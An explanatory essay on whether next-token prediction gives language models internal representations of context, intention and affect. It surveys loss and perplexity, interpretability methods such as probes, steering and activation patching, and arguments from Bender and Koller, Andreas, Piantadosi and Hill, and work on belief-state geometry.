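# Does next-token prediction yield representations that support reasoning about context, intention and affect?

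## What is next-token prediction, and how can one see what a model represents?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of writing, and throughout this stage the model has a single exercise: given the text so far, predict the token that comes next. Many people talk to the resulting systems as if these could follow a conversation, work out what somebody is driving at and notice who is upset with whom. Researchers disagree about whether prediction training builds internal structure that supports this, or only a huge stock of associations between words. (Part of the quarrel is over whether text alone can reveal what its writer meant.)

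A short story breaks off mid-sentence: "Maria moved the keys from the drawer to her coat while Tom was out. Tom came home, already late, and went straight to the". Most readers will expect "drawer" next. To predict this by understanding the story, a reader needs the context, which is the earlier text and the situation it describes, including who was in the room, where the keys are now, and who knows they were moved. The reader also needs Tom's intention. Intention covers what a person is trying to do, the beliefs that guide the attempt, and what a speaker is trying to communicate. Affect covers emotions and moods, including who has them and towards whom. If Tom then mutters "oh, lovely", he is being sarcastic. He is annoyed, probably with Maria, though this isn't stated in the text.

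But a program could also predict "drawer" because keys and drawers appear together in many sentences, or because "drawer" occurred a few words earlier. Because the output is the same either way, much of the evidence on this question comes from looking inside models as well as from testing what they write.

### The prediction and its loss

A model's immediate output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the text contains the real next token, so a program can score the prediction. The score, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to average the loss over the words in a sentence, with each word's probability based on the words before it. Here is the calculation with invented probabilities,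 counting each word as one token.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average loss is 2.84. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.10, both the last loss and the average fall to 2.30. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which here falls from about 17 to 10. A perplexity of 17 roughly matches the uncertainty of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero, so a confident mistake can add a lot to the average.

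Training repeatedly computes this loss on a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) to lower the loss. Nobody labels Tom's belief or mood. Both are latent variables, properties that shape the text without appearing in it, and training favors representing them only to the extent that doing so raises the probability of the right tokens.

### Inside a transformer

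Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The stream passes through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel in which every component reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into next-token probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They vary with the text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

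Attention heads carry information between positions. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and writes a blend of their information into the current stream. At the final "the" of the story, one head might retrieve information from "drawer" and another from "while Tom was out". The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works within a single position and processes what attention has brought in. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head can read earlier positions only as they stand at its own depth. A head in layer 3, for example, cannot use the more processed versions from later layers. This restriction affects any inference that takes several steps.

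So the vector at the latest token may not contain a fact about Tom. The fact can stay at an earlier position until an attention head copies it forward. An experimenter who looks at the wrong layer or position will miss it, so failing to find the fact is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Pretraining, post-training and base models

The prediction stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents. The European Open Source AI Index notes that a base model does not straightforwardly hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. To get an assistant, developers add post-training, which is more training on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for correct results. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew,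 Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by its developer Anthropic, describes the result as a character called the Assistant, which the model writes roughly as a novelist writes a person.

Raschka says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives access to it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes a little further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor. With that essay, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Models are clearly still getting better at prediction, and quickly, but these gains were measured on code,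 and a model can make them without getting any better at predicting Tom.

Public evidence can't easily settle the question for belief and emotion, because most of it comes from models trained both to predict text and to give answers that people reward. If an assistant does well on a test of tact, only the base model can show whether the skill came from prediction or from months of people rewarding tactful answers. Most studies test assistants because people use them, they answer test questions without much coaxing, and companies rarely offer outsiders the base versions of their strongest models. Access to model internals is even rarer. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers working with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them, while most studies of internals needed the weights.

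Pretraining and post-training contribute in different proportions to different representations. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models. It mapped where each model holds the information that determines whether it classifies a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base and post-trained maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed more, since the post-trained version worked when transplanted into the base model but the base version had little effect in the post-trained model. Copying knowledge representations from the base model to the post-trained one nearly always worked, while copying them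 the other way often failed, which suggests that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. One cannot guess in advance whether representations of belief or annoyance will be inherited from the base model, as truthfulness was, or will largely come from post-training, as refusal did.

### Probes

The simplest way to look for a property is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a model's activations. For example, one could train a probe on the activations at the end of many one-line stories to distinguish stories about an angry character from those about a calm one. If the probe succeeds on stories outside its training set, the activations contain something that correlates with anger.

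One problem is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from the activations, as long as they preserve all the information in the input. They therefore also trained probes on a meaningless control task. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all), using ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the model could encode these tags, so a probe could score well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

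A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, and the difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. An MLP probe, which is more powerful, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP could learn random tags nearly as well as real ones. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, one MLP probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Selectivity could also rank layers differently than accuracy did. ELMo's first layer gave higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

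Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on model internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That is slightly too strong, because random labels expose a probe that memorises but not one that detects a different property correlated with the label. If the angry characters in the training stories shout and the calm ones don't, the probe may be detecting exclamation marks rather than anger. The control therefore has to fit the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a given point in a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer. Copying from early points works more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning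 is. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among states at the same point. The real probes still beat the control probes, by 0.284 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Control tasks don't address the other problem, that a probe may find information the model never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses this problem using Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello. A probe can read from the model's activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. The model may use that information to choose moves, or the probe may have pieced the board together from activity that doesn't affect the moves. To find out, researchers altered the activations the probe was reading, and the model's outputs changed accordingly.

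### Steering

Steering is the crudest way to intervene. The experimenter averages a model's activations on texts with some property and on texts without it, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the resulting vector v to the residual stream while the model runs. An activation r becomes r + λv, where λ sets the strength. Adding or removing a single direction can switch a chat model's refusals on and off. Sofroniew and colleagues used averages in a similar way to make their emotion vectors, each of which is a direction for one emotion concept.

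Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering vectors tend to work on average, but on particular questions they may do nothing or push the answer the wrong way. They also work poorly on prompts unlike those they were derived from, and at high strength they make the text worse. Braun found steering more reliable where the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector, and concluded that it fails where a single straight direction is a bad approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. A model may therefore represent a behaviour even when a steering experiment fails.

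A successful steering experiment has a different problem, because the push may put the model into a state that it never reaches by reading. *Why Steering Works* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that natural activations lie in a thin region of the space. On this hypothesis, a small push can adjust behaviour in a targeted way, while a large one leaves the region and damages the model's general ability. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and a shifted point will practically never land on another one. The theorem allows a steered state to be very close to a natural one, but when Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three open models,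 the gaps were large. Judging a given experiment therefore requires knowing the size of the push compared with ordinary activations, which Sofroniew and colleagues report as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vector.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies real activations from one run of a model into another, instead of using invented vectors. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activations there carry information about which landmark it is. The experimenter repeats this for every layer and position of interest. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts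 such techniques for non-experts, uses the same design with the Eiffel Tower.

Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it shows whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows whether the originals were necessary. Suppose that a model predicts "drawer" only if one component represents that Maria moved the keys and another represents that Tom was out. Restoring either one alone will do nothing, but breaking either one will ruin the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one will bring back the answer, but breaking one will do nothing. Real models contain such redundancy. When an experimenter disables one attention head, a backup sometimes takes over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original looked much less important than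 it was.

Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that make the answer a country. Stories about belief need great care because changing "while Tom was out" to "while Tom watched" changes the wording as well as what Tom believes. A patch that changes the answer may therefore transfer only information about the wording.

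Experimenters often want to copy just one direction within the activations, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally take. This can happen when the direction combines two parts, one that varies with the property but is not used later in the model, and one that could drive the output but hardly varies in normal running. Patching along their sum carries the variation in the first part into the second, which activates a normally dormant pathway. One warning sign is that patching part of the activations has a larger effect than patching the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from the 2023 work in which patching a single direction in an MLP layer cut the gap between the model's scores for the two candidate answers by 46.7%, while the figure for patching the entire layer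 was −8%. This sign is not proof, since the direction that the 2023 work accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than its whole layer, and other researchers have replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

Copying activations from real runs does not guarantee a realistic result either. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0), the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. But combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They then measured three common intervention methods on real models and found that all three pushed activations outside their usual distribution. This is often harmless, because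 the deviation does not affect later layers. It does damage when it activates hidden pathways, and an experimenter who watches only the expected output may not notice.

### Four tests

Every one of these methods can mislead, but not in the same way, so a claim gains a good deal when several of them agree. For a claim that prediction training gives a model a representation of somebody's belief, aim or mood, four tests are relevant:

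1. An experimenter can read the property from the activations, and suitable controls rule out the probe's own learning and the obvious shortcuts.
2. Changing the property in the activations changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect.
3. These results hold up in new wordings and new situations.
4. The property is present before post-training, in the base model.

The first two tests have a close counterpart in philosophy. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts activations as a representation if they carry information about a property, if the model uses that information, and if they can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces criteria of this kind to work by Harding in 2023 but disputes the last one, arguing that representing and misrepresenting do not explain anything by themselves.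 Errors are useful evidence on either view. If a model's activations indicate that Tom believes the keys are at the coat, and the model then mistakenly predicts that he will go there, the mistake fits the representation. The third test requires new wordings to guard against surface cues such as the exclamation marks, and the fourth requires a base model because the question is about prediction. A result can pass some tests and fail others, or never be put to them. For instance, steering an assistant can help show whether the model uses the information, but it doesn't address the requirement for a base model.

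None of the four bears on whether a model feels anything. A model represents annoyance when it carries information about annoyance and uses it, much as a reader in a good mood can follow Tom's bad temper. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" where such representations shape the Assistant's own behaviour, and they stress that this does not imply subjective experience. Similarly, a model can represent that Tom thinks the keys are in the drawer without itself believing that they are there.

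## Can text alone reveal what its writer meant?

Tom is complaining when he mutters "oh, lovely", even though the words are praise. A reader can infer this from knowing about the keys, the late hour and Maria. A base model has only words to learn from, in this story and in every other text it trains on. In 2020 two computational linguists argued that a model therefore cannot learn what anybody means, and much of the later dispute responds to their argument.

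### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as whatever can be observed of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define a communicative intent as what a speaker wants to convey or get done. It always concerns something outside language, though that can be as abstract as a bank account. Meaning, for them, is the relation between form and intent, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke. To understand e is to find i. A listener starts from the expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses (for "lovely", it is praise), then works out the intent from the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.

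Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict strings is given the expression (e) in each pair, without the intent (i) or the things that conventional meanings are about. They conclude that no amount of text provides the signal needed to learn what speakers intend, or even what words conventionally mean.

Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, living alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar-looking messages. A may be satisfied,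 because A is supplying the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. The octopus fails, because a useful answer requires connecting words to real sticks and bears, and some inventiveness. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

The sensible advice that today's assistants give about bears doesn't refute the argument as it stands, partly because Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data go beyond form, for instance by pairing text with photographs or marking which dialogues succeeded. Their claim covers a base model trained on text alone, but arguably not an assistant trained on images and people's ratings.

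Bender and Koller's argument depends on the premise that intents cannot be inferred from the data because they are absent from it. Nobody disputes that they are absent, but people infer unseen causes from their effects all the time, and Bender and Koller themselves describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents. They consider this projection too poor because people constantly form new intents about changing circumstances, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus must either memorise or already have meaning from some other source, which is the point in dispute. They also cite research on children, including a finding that infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio. This research is good evidence about infants but weak evidence about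 what a very different learner could extract from far more text.

### Modelling the writer

Those who disagree also start from the fact that intentions shape what people write. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. People are a large part of that reality, and Sutskever thought their thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has also argued in interviews that predicting the next word well requires understanding what came before.

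Much depends on how well the model predicts. A perfect predictor would use every clue to the writer's state of mind that bears on what comes next. A real model lowers its average loss in whatever ways training finds, and many tokens depend far more on grammar and topic than on the writer's mood. Even a perfect predictor needs to distinguish states of mind only when they lead to different text. If annoyance and exhaustion always led Tom to the same words, training would never separate them. So the argument gives a reason to expect some model of the writer, but doesn't establish how detailed it will be. Mathematical work on latent variables makes this more exact. Sutskever also said, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

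Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting text sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He also argues that these representations shape how the model continues the text, much as a writer's intentions shape what the writer says.

Andreas imagines a body of text coming about as follows. A writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I that fits them, and produces an utterance U that fits the intention. The model sees only U, whose probability is

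p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D),

where the sum runs over all combinations of belief, desire and intention. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Its writer probably has other unusual beliefs, and a model that takes this into account will predict the next words better than one that knows only the usual facts about rutabagas.

To test the idea, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten propositions that its author believed. A small neural network learned to predict this text without any labels for authors. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token then identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. That may be the highest accuracy possible. If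 the sets don't overlap and each token is a whole proposition, about 2% of articles come from authors who believe both sets but whose first five propositions all happen to come from one. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, it produced text of that type 89% of the time.

A predictor can recover who believes what, even when the texts it learns from contradict each other. But the network only had to learn which propositions go together, so it would have done just as well if each one had been a meaningless symbol. It learned what each kind of author would assert without learning what the assertions were about, so the result is compatible with Bender and Koller's conclusion.

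Andreas also discusses models trained on real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy, though the network had never seen a star rating. Setting the neuron's value high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. On a test of questions with popular wrong answers, attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to under 20%. Andreas predicts effects like these. However, a model could produce them by tracking kinds of text, such as rave reviews or conspiracy sites, without separating what a writer believes from what the writer wants. Andreas calls such findings narrow slices of belief and intention, and adds that a model trained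 on text by people who disagree has no single set of beliefs of its own.

### What mathematics can establish

Bender and Koller allow one partial exception. Programmers write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 just after the program sets x to 3. Since programmers expect their tests to pass, a learner that could recognise such lines might work out from them what the code does. True statements in English could help in a similar way. A reader of "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", for example, learns that the two descriptions refer to the same animal.

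*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much an ideal learner could get from such assertions. The learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, any number of times, and the result is always correct. It must then turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which cannot make these checks, must determine from the representations alone whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

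This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to its expression, then stores that string's position. "2+2" and "4" get the same number, so the second program compares numbers.

Learning meaning from text can become impossible when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small Python programs that check whether a number n is below a hidden limit, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about numbers up to 1,000, and all were below the limit. These answers fit both an infinite limit and a limit of 1,001, but n = 1,001 is below only the infinite one. The same problem arises wherever the learner stops, so no finite number of questions is enough.

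Merrill and colleagues argue that this strengthens Bender and Koller's case, and note that the result would hold even if the answers revealed speakers' intents. If so, the lack of intents can't be the obstacle. Someone who ran the programs instead of reading about them would face the same problem after any finite number of trials. The theorem is about drawing infinitely many conclusions from finitely many observations, which is hard for every learner. It also allows no errors. But if n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find the limit or show that it lies higher.

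Neither theorem transfers easily to English. The positive one assumes that the values of words never change, which rules out "she", "that" and Tom's "lovely", and that every question gets a truthful answer. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, and they leave dialogue and approximate understanding for later work.

### Meaning without reference

Another way to resist the octopus argument is to reject its account of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view known as conceptual role theory, and that what a word refers to does not determine what it means. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online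 or be larger than a house, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because they pay for it and it gets a letter delivered. On this view, the concept of a stamp gets its meaning mainly from its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

Text contains a lot of evidence about how people's concepts relate to each other, since those concepts produced it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these relations from text to working out gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a result from physics that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a single measurement followed over time. Their view implies that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell what it means, because looking at its training objective isn't enough.

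Piantadosi and Hill accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference is the key to meaning. This is only partly fair, because Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intents, which may concern abstract or imaginary things. "Justice" is therefore no counterexample to their definition. Piantadosi and Hill's postage stamp example is a stronger objection, because it suggests that someone could learn most of what matters about stamps from reading. They concede that the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They also think that models probably do some implicit planning when they write, but in 2022 they had little direct evidence for this.

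Some philosophers would say that the octopus lacks more than a part of meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even on theories that derive meaning from inference, words need some contact with the world, for instance through someone pointing and saying "this is a cat". One answer is that speakers don't need to have had this contact themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any perceptual contact because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference in much the same way. Whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense is a philosophical question that can't be settled by examining its activations.

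### Language and thought

Someone can doubt that models understand Tom and still be impressed by their grammar. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence, knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and social understanding. In the story about the keys, a reader needs formal competence to know that a noun or adjective can follow "straight to the", and functional competence to choose "drawer" over "coat" for the right reason.

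The distinction between formal and functional competence comes from neuroscience. A network of areas in the human brain responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's mental states. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and navigate complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues infer that fluent text is poor evidence of thought, and propose that next-word prediction is enough for formal competence but not necessarily for functional competence. They allow that much of what people know can be learned from language, so they set no firm limit on what models can learn from text. Their description of models' functional competence as patchy is now dated, though the improvement since then fits their point that developers had turned to methods beyond next-word prediction. *The Quo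 Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a similar separation inside five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They chose five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as tracking which box contains the apple. For each task they found a circuit, a part of the model that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance on the task when activations from a different input replace those in the rest of the model. The circuits were small, averaging from 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3.00% for recalling the colours of objects.

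Hanna and colleagues found that models' circuits for formal tasks share few connections with each other. If models had a language network like the brain's, these circuits should share many connections with each other and few with the functional ones. The median overlap between two circuits, measured as the connections they share divided by all the connections in either, was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional and mixed pairs. But when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, so circuits with few connections in common can evidently still support related tasks.

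Since these were base models, prediction alone had given them some ability to keep track of a situation. But tracking a box of apples is still very different from reasoning about a person like Tom. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it and circuits are easiest to find for tasks that models do well.

### Three kinds of understanding

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* divides the question of whether models understand into three questions. It treats understanding as grasping connections, and looks for different kinds of connection inside models.

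Understanding a concept involves recognizing the same thing in different forms. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under various descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model said its own physical form was the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, though the activation was far above its normal range. Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained on images, so the result can't show what a model learns from text alone.

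State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping those facts up to date. The main example is Othello-GPT, the board game model whose moves changed when researchers altered its representation of the board. It trained only on lists of moves, yet it made legal moves even in a quarter of the game tree that researchers had withheld from training. Linear probes failed to find black and white discs in its activations, but succeeded once researchers looked for the current player's discs ("mine") and the opponent's ("yours"). A probe for Tom's belief could likewise fail if the model represents the situation in terms the experimenter hasn't thought of.

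Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the new ones right. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and to add them by rotating around circles. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, so in this case accurate prediction of the training data was not enough to produce the rule.

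Beckmann and Queloz stress that models run many mechanisms of very different quality in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 makes a rough estimate of the sum, uses separate mechanisms to work out its last digits, and combines the results. Researchers have also found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the premises are can override it. Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that matter only for particular inputs and found that models lost much of their ability to recite text but mostly kept their logical reasoning. A model may therefore represent Tom's belief and follow a shortcut to "drawer" at the same time.

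### Evidence and definitions

Researchers could settle much of this with probes and interventions. They can test whether a base model represents a writer's beliefs separately from the writer's aims and from the facts, and whether it uses those representations to predict the next word. They can also test Piantadosi and Hill's claim that the relations among a model's concepts resemble those among people's concepts. Pavlick, whose view *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports, argues that even grounding is an empirical question, because researchers can check whether a model's representations have the structure that contact with the world should give them.

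Bender and Koller argue that internal representations lack meaning unless something links them to the world outside language. Suppose an experimenter patched a few activations in a base model and its reading of Tom's "oh, lovely" switched from complaint to praise. Bender and Koller could accept that the model had learned a useful reflection of Tom's meaning and still deny that it understood him. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement is probably about what "understand" means.

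## What does the training objective push a model to represent?

Next-token prediction rewards a model for tracking a writer's state of mind whenever that state affects which words come next. Andreas uses this reasoning to argue that language models come to model the writers of their training text.

Suppose that half of the customers who write to a shop are frustrated and half are satisfied. A frustrated customer writes "still waiting" with probability 0.08, and a satisfied one with probability 0.01. When the phrase appears, Bayes' rule gives the probability that its writer is frustrated:

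(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 8/9.

The next word is "refund" with probability 0.30 if the customer is frustrated and 0.03 if satisfied. The best prediction weights these probabilities by how likely each mood is, which gives 8/9 × 0.30 + 1/9 × 0.03 = 0.27. A predictor that ignores the evidence about mood weights the two moods equally and gives 0.165.

Because "refund" follows 27% of the time, the better predictor has an average loss of 0.583 in predicting whether the next word is "refund", while the other has 0.618. The difference is about 0.035 nats (the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). This gain on one word is small, but the same mood affects many other words in the message, and training adds up the gains over a huge number of messages.

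The loss depends only on the predictions, though, so it does not require a concept of frustration. A model without one would do just as well if it stored the rule "after 'still waiting', give 'refund' a probability of 0.27". It would also do as well if it tracked whether a parcel was late, provided that late parcels and frustration always went together in the training text.

A model might learn such a concept because it is more compact than a list of separate rules. If 20 phrases carry evidence about mood and can appear in any combination, a list with one rule per combination needs over a million entries, while a running score needs only 20 numbers. If the phrases are independent of each other once the mood is fixed, each one adds a constant to the log odds of frustration. For example, "still waiting" adds ln 8, or about 2.08. A model with limited capacity and data will probably learn the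 score more easily. But this argument is about learning rather than the loss, and the score could still track late parcels instead of frustration.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

Sutskever's remark that good prediction means understanding the underlying reality is hard to test as it stands. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* as a natural intuition that lacks a formal statement, and they use the mathematics of optimal prediction to provide one.

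Shai and colleagues imagine that a machine with hidden states produces the text. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the tokens can work out the probability that it is in each hidden state. They call this set of probabilities a belief state, a technical term unrelated to beliefs like Tom's about the keys. In the shop, the belief state after "still waiting" is (8/9, 1/9).

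When a new token x arrives, the observer updates the belief state η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples is a machine that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can tell that the random bit comes next, because if the 0 had been random, the fixed 0 would have followed it. After "10", the observer can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, but the token after that is certain to be 0 after "01" and has a one in four chance of being 0 after "10".

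So two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token and different predictions for later ones. A predictor that discarded the difference would lose nothing immediately and do worse one step later. For a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward and can't look back, a theorem says that the best possible next-token prediction requires keeping all the information relevant to the future. Shai and colleagues note that the consequence for transformers is less obvious. (A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so it could in principle recompute what it had discarded.)

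They therefore trained small transformers on text from such machines. One machine, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself.

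The second machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The activations of all the trained model's layers together contained a good map of these states, though no single layer did. Distances between the states in the model closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Training the model to predict the next token had therefore led it to represent information about later tokens as well.

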